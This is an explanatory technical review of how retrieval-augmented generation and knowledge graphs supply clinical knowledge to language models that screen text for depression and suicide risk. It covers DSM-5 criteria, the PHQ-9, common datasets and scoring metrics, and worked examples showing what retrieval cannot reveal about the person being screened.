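# Retrieval and knowledge graphs as grounding for language-model judgements in mental-health screening

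## Screening people by their words, and what it means to ground the judgement

In mental-health screening by language model, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language) judges from something a person has written or said whether that person may be depressed, suicidal or otherwise unwell. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, found 95 peer-reviewed studies of language models in mental health published up to August 2024, of which 67 dealt with screening or detection.

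Two techniques are meant to tie such judgements to clinical knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up passages relevant to the input and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as "insomnia, is a symptom of, major depressive disorder", and a retrieval system can follow those links as well as search for passages. Both are ways of grounding a model's statements, which means tying them to an identifiable source outside the model, though a grounded statement can still be false.

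*Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a Reddit post whose writer makes emergency house calls. She feels unsafe driving to them alone at night and frequently brings her husband along, which she calls unfair to him. He is miserable with his hour's commute and their isolation in the country, and the couple feel they have no social life. Ge and colleagues gave the post to four models, each with retrieved clinical material in its prompt, and asked how depressed the writer was. All four answered "severe" and, under the heading "sadness", cited the husband's unhappiness among their reasons. Human annotators had also labelled the post "severe", so all four answers counted as correct.

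### Screening and diagnosis

Screening checks people who have no diagnosis, to decide who should have a fuller assessment, which may lead to a diagnosis. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), recommends screening for major depression in all adults who have no diagnosed mental disorder and no recognisable signs of one. Every positive result should lead to further assessment, to confirm the diagnosis, gauge its severity and look for other problems.

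The task force found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening for suicide risk against the harms. It lists needless referral and treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma as harms of false alarms. USPSTF's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), a summary reprinted in a journal for family doctors, has the same two conclusions.

This advice assumes a clinic, with staff who can carry out the second step. A language model needs only text, so organisations outside clinics could screen people too. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that scored 469,692 Reddit posts for depression risk, and proposes using the resulting index for psychological triage. An employer could run a similar program on staff messages, or a school on pupils' essays, without telling the people concerned. A patient who fills in a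 questionnaire at a surgery at least knows about it and can dispute the result. The USPSTF says the benefit of screening depends on follow-up, but on a platform it may be nobody's job to follow up a flag.

### The clinical yardsticks

The usual definition of depression comes from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, whose 2022 revision (DSM-5-TR) left the criteria unchanged. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints them. The person must have had at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how they functioned before:

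1. depressed mood most of the day, nearly every day
2. markedly less interest or pleasure in almost all activities
3. a significant change in weight or appetite
4. insomnia, or sleeping too much
5. agitation or slowing that other people can observe
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness, or excessive or inappropriate guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or making decisions
9. recurrent thoughts of death (more than a fear of dying), suicidal thoughts, or a suicide plan or attempt

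At least one of the five symptoms must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment, and they must not be due to a substance or another medical condition. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder also requires that no psychotic disorder better explains the episode and that the person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode.

According to a note in the criteria, bereavement or financial ruin can bring intense sadness, poor sleep and poor appetite that resemble a depressive episode, and telling the two apart takes clinical judgement about the person's history and culture. Someone who posts about a lost job and a week of bad nights is this sort of case.

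The same label also covers people with very different symptoms, as *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* points out. The five-of-nine rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people can meet it with only one symptom in common.

The PHQ-9 (the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire) turns the nine symptoms into questions. The person rates how often each has troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 to 14 counts as moderate, and 10 is the standard cut-off for a positive screen. In 47 studies with 11,234 participants that USPSTF cites, the questionnaire at that cut-off identified 85% of the people whom an interview had found to have major depression, and correctly screened out 85% of those without it. Unlike the PHQ-9, which asks about every symptom,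 a post contains only what its writer chose to mention, so a post that doesn't mention sleep is not evidence that its writer sleeps well.

Many studies of suicide risk rely on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *Instruments to assess suicide risk* describes its four sections, which cover the severity of suicidal thoughts, their intensity, suicidal behaviour, and the lethality of any attempt. The five levels of severity are a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts without a method, active thoughts with a method, intent, and intent with a plan. The upper levels matter most for prediction. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) reports that, among adolescents, the risk of a later attempt predicted by a history of suicidal thoughts with intent was four times that predicted by current suicidal thoughts or higher depression ratings.

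### What a model does when it classifies text

*Menta* (2025), a small model meant to run on a user's own device, screens for depression with a bare question, "What level of depression is the person experiencing?", and four numbered answers, of which 2 means moderate depression. Its prompt for suicide risk uses five categories from a Reddit dataset that psychiatrists labelled with the Columbia scale as their guide. The numbers do not rise with severity, because 3 stands for "attempt" and 4 for "indicator", a milder category than suicidal thoughts.

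A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before it. When the prompt ends with a post and a request for a digit, the model computes how likely "0", "1", "2" and "3" are to come next, and the software either picks the most likely token or samples one according to the probabilities. Models trained to reason write out intermediate steps first, which lets them go through criteria one by one, but they generate each step in the same way.

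Ge and colleagues put the task as a formula:

(ŷ, E) = LLM(P, K, I)

Here P is the person's posts, I is the instructions, and K is any outside knowledge a retrieval system has fetched. The model outputs a label ŷ and an explanation E. Without retrieval, K is empty, although designers often write definitions of the severity levels into I, as Ge and colleagues did. The model generates E in the same way as ŷ, so a fluent explanation may fit the label without describing how the model reached it.

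A model can attempt the task with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot prompting), with a few (few-shot prompting), or after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning). In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) tested seven models zero-shot on 100 interview transcripts, asking each to predict the person's answers to the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, the most accurate, matched 48.9% of the answers on the four-point scale and 75.9% when the answers were reduced to yes or no. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and much stronger models exist now, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

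### Two sources of unsupported inference

An unsupported inference is a statement about a person that neither their own words nor correct clinical knowledge justifies. The model may have the clinical knowledge wrong, for instance by counting any fear of dying as the ninth DSM symptom when the manual rules that out. Or it may have the criteria right but assert something about the person that the text does not show.

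The house-call post led to both kinds of error. The misery it describes is the husband's, and a definition of sadness would not correct a model that attributed it to his wife. Three of the models also listed her fear of driving alone at night under "restlessness", which is closer to an error of clinical knowledge, since the DSM symptom is physical agitation that others can see. All four counted the couple's lack of a social life as a loss of interest in people, though a complaint about isolation suggests the interest is still there. The printed text gives no duration for any of this.

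Ge and colleagues judge the same outputs more favourably. They describe the symptoms the models found as valid, and rank GPT-4o first because it also identified guilt, in the remark about being unfair to the husband. The DSM criterion requires excessive or inappropriate guilt nearly every day, and a passing remark about a real imposition falls far short of that.

Retrieved clinical text can improve a model's understanding of symptoms, but it doesn't provide information about the person being screened. A passage from the DSM may correct the model's idea of agitation, but to learn how the writer has slept for the past two weeks, someone has to search her other posts or ask her.

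### Where the data and the labels come from

Most studies work with public posts. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, pooled 67 studies published between 2022 and early 2025 that predicted depression from social media. Of these, 52.2% used data from Twitter, now X, and 29.9% used data from Reddit. About 79% judged single posts, and about a fifth combined posts from a user's history. The main alternative is interview transcripts, especially the DAIC-WOZ collection that Teferra and colleagues used, which pairs each interview with the person's own questionnaire answers.

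Every study needs labels to score the model against, and these seldom come from a clinician. A figure of about 75% circulates for datasets with weak labels, and it needs care. Tang and colleagues take it from earlier papers, and it covers crowd annotation as well as forum membership and self-disclosure ("I was diagnosed with depression"). Their own count of label sources gives a different picture:

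| Source of the label | Share | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, including partly automated mood tags | 76.5% | How the text reads to someone else |
| Self-report scale such as the PHQ-9 | 10.3% | The person's own answers |
| Clinician's assessment or medical record | 7.4% | A professional judgement of the person |
| Self-disclosure in the text | 5.9% | What the person says about a diagnosis |

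So most labels come from annotators reading posts, and outright self-disclosure is rare. The annotators face the same limits as the model. The house-call post comes from DepSeverity, a set of 3,553 Reddit posts that two experts sorted into four levels of depression using the DSM-5 criteria. Those posts average roughly 100 tokens, and nobody can establish two weeks of symptoms from so little text. When a model agrees with such a label, it may only have made the same unsupported inference as the annotator.

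Labels based on forum membership are cruder still. SWMH, a set of 54,412 Reddit posts, has five classes, and one of them, "Offmychest", is the name of a forum. The Columbia-based Reddit set was designed more carefully. Four psychiatrists assessed 500 users, with far more text for each. Tang and colleagues report that models trained on clinical interviews and standard scales do significantly worse than those trained on crowd tags. The test statistic they print (t = −0.12) does not fit the significance they claim (p < .001), so the size of that gap is uncertain.

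### How studies keep score

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the screen does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it falls as the condition becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Balanced accuracy is the share of cases the model labels correctly in each class, averaged over all classes. Weighted F1 combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity) into one score for each class, then averages those scores in proportion to class size.

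Accuracy overstates a model's performance when most cases belong to one class. In Teferra and colleagues' yes-or-no test, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the seven models but the lowest Matthews correlation, 0.25, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Weighted F1 has a milder form of the same problem. In DepSeverity, 72.9% of the posts carry the lowest label, "minimum". A program that always answered "minimum" would have a balanced accuracy of 0.25, chance level for four classes, but a weighted F1 of about 0.61. Ge and colleagues tested seven models zero-shot on that set, and the models' balanced accuracies were between 0.35 and 0.41. If the test posts had the same mix of labels as the full set, only two of the seven, Qwen3-32B (0.662) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.645), clearly beat that program on weighted F1.

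## How retrieval and knowledge graphs supply clinical knowledge to a model

In the zero-shot tests on DepSeverity, each model had the post, the instructions, definitions of the severity levels and what it had learned in training. It received no retrieved knowledge, which is K in Ge and colleagues' formula. Text retrieval and knowledge graphs are two ways to supply K, but researchers had first tried simpler ways of giving models clinical knowledge.

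### Clinical knowledge before retrieval

Most early screening programs were classifiers, networks that output a label and no text. Some researchers built clinical knowledge into the network itself. *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) describes PSAT, a late and elaborate example. PSAT extends BERT, a Google language model that turns text into numbers but doesn't generate text. The team rewrote the PHQ-9 as machine-readable entries such as "Q1, loss of pleasure", each with a code from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. PSAT has nine attention blocks, one per question, and each block weights the words of a post by how well they match its question. A clinician can see which questions contributed most to the label. Switching to another questionnaire requires a different set of blocks and new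 training.

Qin, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Read, Diagnose and Chat*, put the knowledge in the prompt instead. Their system, Chat-Diagnose, gives a language model an abbreviated list of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression and a selection of a user's tweets, and asks whether the user is depressed and why. Every user gets the same list, so the system doesn't look up any clinical knowledge. The list leaves out the two-week period, the five-symptom minimum, the impairment requirement and the exclusions. The model can apply these criteria only if it learned them in training.

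Retrieval is worthwhile when the source material is too long to fit in the prompt, or when nobody knows in advance which part will be relevant to a post. This applies to the whole DSM, a large set of guidelines, thousands of labelled posts, or ten years of one person's writing. A system that screens only for depression doesn't need retrieval to supply the criteria for a depressive episode, because they fit on a page and can be pasted into the prompt.

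### Looking up passages

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model to answer factual questions using Wikipedia as well as what it had learned in training. Systems for mental health use much the same method.

The designer starts by choosing a corpus. Ge and colleagues assembled clinical materials, professional literature and diagnostic standards, including parts of the DSM-5 and of the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A search can return only what is in the corpus, so this choice determines what counts as clinical knowledge.

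Software then cuts the corpus into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Where the cuts fall matters more in a diagnostic manual than in an encyclopedia. With 100-word passages, the nine symptoms of depression could end up in one passage and the exclusions in the next, and a search might return only the symptoms.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on graph-based retrieval, uses 1,536 numbers per document for its plain RAG baseline. The same embedding model also turns the query into a vector. In a screening system, the query is usually the post itself, as it was for Ge and colleagues.

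The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the query is (2, 2, 1), a passage at (2, 1, 2) scores 8/9, or 0.89, and a passage at (0, 3, 4) scores 10/15, or 0.67, so the search ranks the first one higher. The search keeps the k highest-scoring passages, and k is often ten, as in *ConRAG*.

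Many systems add a re-ranker. The first search compares vectors that the embedding model computed separately for the query and each passage, so it captures the gist of each text but little of how they relate. A re-ranker takes the query and one passage together and outputs a single score. This is too slow for millions of passages but quick enough for the few dozen that the first search returns. Lewis and colleagues did well without a re-ranker, while Ge and colleagues and *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) used one.

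Finally the software puts the surviving passages into the prompt, often as a numbered list, and the model generates its answer token by token as it would without them. The 2020 design handled this last step differently. Its generator produced an answer for each passage separately, and the system averaged the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In this formula, x is the input, y is the output, z is a passage, and the sum runs over the top k passages. Suppose the retriever gives two passages weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the generator gives the label "severe" a probability of 0.3 with the first and 0.8 with the second. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. Present-day systems usually put all the passages in one prompt, after which the retrieval scores have no effect. The model receives barely relevant passages as plain text alongside the best one and has to determine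 which to use.

### Criteria, labelled posts and the person's own history

The same search can run over different collections, most obviously clinical criteria and guidelines, which define symptoms and disorders in general. According to Ge and colleagues, Kermani and colleagues retrieved clinical documents to help a Llama model label tweets and Reddit posts.

A second collection holds posts that annotators have labelled. The search finds the posts most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt with their labels. This is few-shot prompting with examples chosen for similarity, whereas Ge and colleagues chose the examples for their few-shot tests at random. Antony and Schoene, in the same survey, used vector search in this way on people's timelines of posts. The model gets examples to imitate but no definition, and if an annotator read too much into a post, the model may imitate that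 too.

Only the person's own earlier words can add facts about the person. Wang and colleagues, whose work Ge and colleagues also describe, retrieved relevant posts from a user's history to help a model summarise how that user's mental state had changed. In the formula, this material belongs to P, the person's posts, and not to K. Chat-Diagnose also had to select from a user's posts, because their tweets could run to tens of thousands of words, more than the models of 2023 could take in. Qin and colleagues tried selecting random tweets, the most recent tweets, and the tweets that GPT-3.5 rated most negative, though the last method would make almost anyone look more depressed than they are.

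### Clinical knowledge as a graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of two entities and the relation between them. The entities are the graph's nodes and the relations are its edges. Many triples share an entity, so a program can connect two facts even when no passage mentions both.

Some of these graphs merge existing databases. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, combined 20 sources into PrimeKG, which covers 17,080 diseases and has 129,375 nodes and about four million edges of 30 types. They built it mainly for research on drugs and disease biology. Links between anatomy and proteins or between pairs of drugs make up 70% of the edges, while links from diseases to phenotypes (observable traits and symptoms) make up 3.7%.

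Psychiatry is a small part of PrimeKG. *MHGraphBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 psychiatric disorders from the graph and seven types of direct link, for a total of 4,621 triples. Three of the types concern drugs, and the others link a disorder to another disorder, a protein, an environmental exposure or a phenotype. The phenotype links are the most useful for judging a post.

Deciding what counts as one disorder takes work. Chandak and colleagues give the example of autism. Clinicians have identified three subtypes, but one of the paper's source vocabularies lists 37, another lists 192 and a third has six entries.

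The alternative is to have a language model extract the graph from text by giving it one passage at a time and asking for entities and relations. This is inexpensive and can cover any corpus, including the DSM, but it can also lose hedges. *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates extraction with a sentence about cardiologists who "assess symptoms to identify potential heart issues", from which the model would take the triple "Cardiologists diagnose Heart Disease", dropping "potential".

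To use a knowledge graph on a post, a system must first link the writer's phrases to the graph's nodes, even though people who can't sleep seldom write "insomnia". Dalal and colleagues extracted about 18,000 key phrases from their datasets, kept the roughly 4,700 that SNOMED CT covers, and matched them to PHQ-9 questions by cosine similarity with a cut-off of 0.80. They used Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, to catch everyday language. Without a cut-off, a system attaches each phrase to its nearest node, however weak the match.

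From there the system follows edges. One step leads from a symptom to the disorders that include it. A second step could lead from a disorder to the findings that rule it out, as a past manic episode rules out major depressive disorder, but PrimeKG has no edge type for this. Its nearest equivalent is a small group of "negative" links, which mark phenotypes that a disease does not have. A designer who wants exclusion criteria must extract them from the DSM or write them in by hand.

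The five-of-nine rule is even harder to represent in a graph, because it combines nine symptoms, a count and a two-week period, while a single triple links only two things. The practical solution is to attach the rule as text to the disorder's node. PrimeKG already includes similar text describing symptoms and risk factors for many diseases.

The last step turns the result back into language. *KET-RAG* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the system finds the "seed" nodes closest to the query, takes the part of the graph around them, writes it out as sentences and puts those in the prompt, so the model never works on the graph itself.

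### LightRAG and HippoRAG

Two general-purpose systems appear in mental-health experiments, and they use their graphs differently. LightRAG has a language model extract the graph and write a short summary of every entity and relation. For each query, the model writes specific keywords, which the system matches to entities, and broad keywords, which it matches to relations. The system then adds the direct neighbours of the matches and puts the summaries in the prompt with excerpts from the original text.

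HippoRAG also extracts triples, but it uses them to find passages. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this with a search for a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease. If one passage places the professor at Stanford and another describes the research, a search that compares passages one by one may rank neither high. A graph links both facts to the professor's node.

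The system adds an edge between any two phrases whose cosine similarity is above 0.8. On one test corpus, the graph had 107,448 triples and between about 146,000 and 192,000 of these synonym edges, depending on the embedding model. A good share of its links therefore came from the same kind of similarity that ordinary retrieval uses.

HippoRAG scores passages with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. The algorithm models a random walk that starts at one of the nodes matching the query and follows random edges, with a 0.5 probability at each step of jumping back to a starting node. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there, and a passage's score is the sum of the scores of the phrases in it. HippoRAG also gives a starting node less weight if it occurs in many passages, an adjustment called "node specificity". In a diagnostic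 manual, this should reduce the weight of insomnia, which is a symptom of many disorders.

| | Passage retrieval | LightRAG | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search compares with the query | Passages | Entities and relations | Phrases in the graph |
| What the query turns into | One vector | Specific and broad keywords | Names and key phrases |
| Use of links | None | Adds direct neighbours | Spreads scores through the graph |
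| What enters the prompt | Passages | Summaries and excerpts | Passages |

HippoRAG found more of the needed passages than the best conventional retriever on two sets of multi-step factual questions, and slightly fewer on a third. Those questions name people, places and things, which give the system a starting point. A post such as "can't face anyone today" names none of these, so a screening system has to link its phrases to clinical terms first or search with the whole post. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) presents HippoRAG 2, which makes more use of whole passages and of the language model at query time. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that HippoRAG 2 matches the query against passages as well as phrases.

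### One post through both pipelines

This example uses an invented post: "Slept three hours again. Nothing's fun since I lost the job. I feel useless." The corpus consists of six passages paraphrasing the DSM. All the similarity and re-ranker scores below are made up for illustration.

| Passage | Cosine similarity | Re-ranker score |
|---|---|---|
| Manic episode: less need for sleep, such as feeling rested after three hours | 0.71 | 0.22 |
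| Depressive episode: five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder: excessive worry for six months, with symptoms such as poor sleep | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Adjustment disorder: distress that starts within three months of a stressful event | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Note on loss: bereavement or financial ruin can bring similar feelings | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Exclusions for major depressive disorder: a past manic episode, among others | 0.44 | 0.31 |

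The mania passage ranks first on cosine similarity because, like the post, it mentions three hours of sleep. But it describes people who feel fine on three hours, and this writer evidently doesn't. The re-ranker, which scores the post and each passage together, moves it to the bottom. With k set to 3, the prompt includes the passage on depressive episodes, the note on loss, and the passage on adjustment disorder. The exclusions are left out because they share few words with the post.

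The graph pipeline starts with phrases. "Slept three hours again" matches the node "insomnia" at 0.84 and "reduced need for sleep" at 0.81, and the system takes the closer one. "Nothing's fun" goes to "loss of interest", and "I feel useless" to "worthlessness". To keep the arithmetic short, the graph covers only the passages on depressive episodes, exclusions, anxiety and mania. It has no node near "lost the job", so that phrase drops out at the 0.80 cut-off. The graph has six edges:

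- insomnia, is a symptom of, major depressive disorder
- loss of interest, is a symptom of, major depressive disorder
- worthlessness, is a symptom of, major depressive disorder
- insomnia, is a symptom of, generalised anxiety disorder
- major depressive disorder, is ruled out by, manic episode
- reduced need for sleep, is a symptom of, manic episode

The path to the exclusion criterion runs from insomnia to major depressive disorder to manic episode. If HippoRAG's walk starts with equal probability at each of the three matched symptoms and ignores node specificity, major depressive disorder gets the highest score, 0.27, although the writer never mentions it. Generalised anxiety disorder gets 0.06, because insomnia is the only matched symptom linked to it, and manic episode gets 0.04. Adding up the scores of the phrases in each passage gives 0.90 for the depressive episode passage, 0.30 for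 exclusions, 0.29 for anxiety and 0.05 for mania. These figures are exact for the toy graph, which is also invented.

This time the exclusions rank in the top three, but the method depends on the first link. If the system had matched "slept three hours" to "reduced need for sleep", the mania passage would have scored 0.33 instead of 0.05. The walk also ignores the names of the relations, so a score passes along "is ruled out by" just as it does along "is a symptom of", and the difference is clear only from the text of the passage.

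With the passages from the first pipeline, the final prompt could look like this:

> Use the clinical passages to judge how depressed the writer of the post is. For each symptom, quote the words that support it or write "not stated". Do not guess how long a symptom has lasted. End with one label: minimum, mild, moderate or severe.
>
> Passage 1. A depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The nine are low mood, loss of interest, change in weight or appetite, poor or excessive sleep, agitation or slowing, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide.
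>
> Passage 2. Bereavement or financial ruin can bring sadness, poor sleep and poor appetite that resemble a depressive episode. Telling them apart takes clinical judgement.
>
> Passage 3. Adjustment disorder is distress that starts within three months of a stressful event and is out of proportion to it or impairs daily life.
>
> Post: "Slept three hours again. Nothing's fun since I lost the job. I feel useless."

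A HippoRAG-style system would put its own top three passages in the same place. A LightRAG-style system would add excerpts from the corpus and sentences such as "Insomnia is a symptom of major depressive disorder and of generalised anxiety disorder" and "A past manic episode rules out major depressive disorder". It adds only direct neighbours of what the search matches, so a search that matched only the three symptoms would retrieve the disorders but not the rule about manic episodes. It would also retrieve that rule if a keyword matched major depressive disorder.

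Telling the model to write "not stated" is a design choice. Ge and colleagues' prompt tells the model to list as many symptom-related phrases as possible, which may help explain the stretched readings of the house-call post. Here, a careful reader would find some support for three of the nine symptoms. "Again" means more than one bad night, but the writer doesn't say when the job ended. A model given the criteria can notice that three symptoms are fewer than the required five and that nothing in the post shows they have lasted two weeks. No retrieved passage can show whether the writer is eating or has ever been manic.

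### What proponents expect

Retrieval is expected, first, to give the model correct criteria. Ge and colleagues argue that tying a model's output to outside facts greatly lowers the risk that it invents something. The early evidence came from trivia. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, and they judged the question written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the one written without it in 7.1%. Wikipedia covers most quiz topics, but screening also depends on facts about the person being screened, which no reference work contains.

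Proponents also expect retrieval to keep a model's knowledge current. A model's training stops at some date, but anyone can replace a document in the corpus it searches. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document collection updated what their system could answer. Updating matters more for drugs and guidelines than for the definition of depression, which the DSM-5-TR did not change.

Extracted graphs can retain outdated rules. LightRAG adds a new document's nodes and edges to the existing graph, so a superseded rule stays until somebody deletes it. For example, DSM-IV excluded most people bereaved within the past two months from a diagnosis of a depressive episode, and DSM-5 dropped that exclusion. A graph built from both editions would contain both rules. Curated graphs also go out of date. Chandak and colleagues downloaded PrimeKG's sources in the spring and early summer of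 2021, though they include instructions for updating it.

Retrieval is also meant to make answers checkable, since a clinician can read the passage a model cites. But the clinician can't see whether the model used that passage. When the system built by Lewis and colleagues generated the titles of Hemingway's novels, the retrieved documents mattered for the first token of each title and hardly at all afterwards, which suggests that the model finished the titles from memory. On one set of questions, it also answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This is useful in a quiz, but in screening it means that a label can come from the model's own associations while a DSM passage appears to be its source.

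Many researchers want explanations in clinical terms. Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2024), in *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media*, argue that knowledge graphs and clinical questionnaires can ground explanations in constructs that clinicians have validated. Dalal and colleagues say clinicians need to see how a system's output relates to the guidelines they work with. Qin and colleagues hope that a good explanation will persuade users to seek help. For all these purposes, an explanation must be right about the person as well as use clinical terms. In the house-call post, for example, the models used the clinical term "sadness" but applied it to the wrong spouse.

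The claim most specific to graphs is that they help separate disorders that share symptoms. Ge and colleagues write that when a symptom such as fatigue or sadness belongs to several disorders, a graph-based system is "compelled" to look for the features that distinguish them, but nothing in LightRAG or HippoRAG forces this search. In the toy graph, depression outscored anxiety because more of the writer's symptoms connect to it. Counting matches this way can go wrong when a writer mentions only shared symptoms. A graph can bring the distinguishing feature into the prompt, in this case the six months of excessive worry that a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires. The writer of the post doesn't mention worry, so someone would have to ask about it.

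## Missing knowledge, missing facts and base rates

Retrieving clinical knowledge can fill gaps in what a model knows, but it can't supply facts that a person left out of their post. The invented post from the last section leaves out many: "Slept three hours again. Nothing's fun since I lost the job. I feel useless."

### What the writer doesn't say

| DSM-5 requirement | What the writer says | What is missing |
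|---|---|---|
| Five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest | Poor sleep, no enjoyment, feeling useless | Mood, appetite or weight, agitation or slowing, energy, concentration, thoughts of death |
| All within the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day | "Again" and "since I lost the job" | When the job ended, and how many nights were bad |
| Significant distress or impairment | "I feel useless" suggests distress | Whether the writer is managing daily life |
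| No substance or medical condition as the cause | Nothing | Alcohol, drugs, medicines, physical illness |
| No psychotic disorder that explains it better | Nothing | Any history of psychosis |
| No past manic or hypomanic episode | Nothing | Any history of mania |

Only the writer, medical records or the writer's earlier posts could fill in the right-hand column.

In the notation of Ge and colleagues, P is the person's posts and K is the retrieved knowledge. Let F be some fact about the writer, such as a past manic episode. The system chooses K by comparing the post with a corpus that contains nothing about this writer. So for a reader who already has the clinical knowledge in K,

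p(F | P, K) = p(F | P)

The passage does not change the probability of past mania. A model with poorer knowledge may learn something from K, such as how often people with these symptoms turn out to have had a manic episode. But that rate describes a population and does not establish whether this writer has had one.

Retrieved criteria could even make matters worse. A model given the two-week rule and the label "severe" may write that the symptoms have lasted two weeks, even when no duration was reported, because the criteria require one.

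### Noticing that something is missing

The best reply to this argument is that clinical knowledge includes knowing what to ask. A model that had no information about the exclusion for mania would have no reason to mention it. With the criteria in its prompt, the model can write "not stated" beside duration, impairment and past mania, or ask the writer about them. Retrieval would then reduce unsupported inferences without adding any facts about the writer, because the model would not draw a conclusion from incomplete information.

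*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would abstain when a note contained too little information for a diagnosis, using 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each anonymised note contained enough information, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The models then read the complete notes and were told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, and otherwise to abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that did contain enough information.

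In another test, the models saw each note one section at a time, starting with the symptoms at admission, and were not told to ask for more. At that first stage, GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, Claude Opus 4.6 in over half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Diagnoses the models made before the psychiatrists thought the evidence was sufficient were less accurate than those made on time.

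These were hospital patients, and only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the abstention rates are imprecise. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The instruction to abstain was also general, and a model might do better with a prompt that lists every DSM requirement and calls for "not stated" for each gap. But the results count against assuming that a model will use the criteria this way just because they are in its prompt.

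A system can ask for missing facts only if the person can answer. A chatbot or a clinic's intake form can ask a follow-up question, but a program that scores half a million old Reddit posts has to leave those facts unknown.

Screening, however, doesn't require a diagnosis. The PHQ-9 has no questions about mania, drugs or thyroid disease either, which the follow-up assessment covers. A flag that means "worth a closer look" can be useful even if the post supports only three symptoms, provided that people who write such posts are depressed often enough. The missing facts matter most when the system goes beyond a flag and reports "severe depression" or lists symptoms the post doesn't mention.

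### Less to repair in a stronger model

The criteria for depression are short, and textbooks and websites often reprint them, so a large model has probably learned them in training. Retrieval can correct only what the model has wrong, but every passage added to the prompt could mislead it. One example is the passage on mania that ranked first for the post above because both mentioned three hours of sleep.

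A small calculation shows how these two effects trade off. Let g be the share of cases that a model gets wrong for lack of clinical knowledge, r the share of those that retrieval puts right, and d the share of the remaining cases that retrieval spoils. To keep it simple, assume that the model would otherwise be right. The net gain is

g × r − (1 − g) × d

If r = 0.5 and d = 0.05 (both invented values), a weak model with g = 0.30 gains 0.15 and loses 0.035, a net gain of 11.5 percentage points. A strong model with g = 0.04 gains 0.02 and loses 0.048, a net loss of 2.8 points. At these values of r and d, retrieval makes a model worse once g falls below about 9%.

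The argument depends on d staying constant as models improve. But d may also shrink, because a stronger model may be better at ignoring an irrelevant passage. If d shrinks as fast as g, retrieval stays worthwhile. Expert checks of generated answers, covered in a later section, give some evidence that the gains shrink in stronger models.

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models without reference material could diagnose simulated patients covering 23 psychiatric disorders. The models interviewed the patients, who revealed their symptoms, how long these had lasted and how far they interfered with life only when asked. Three strong models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, reached the right diagnosis in 70% to 77% of interviews. Two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, did so in 41% to 51%.

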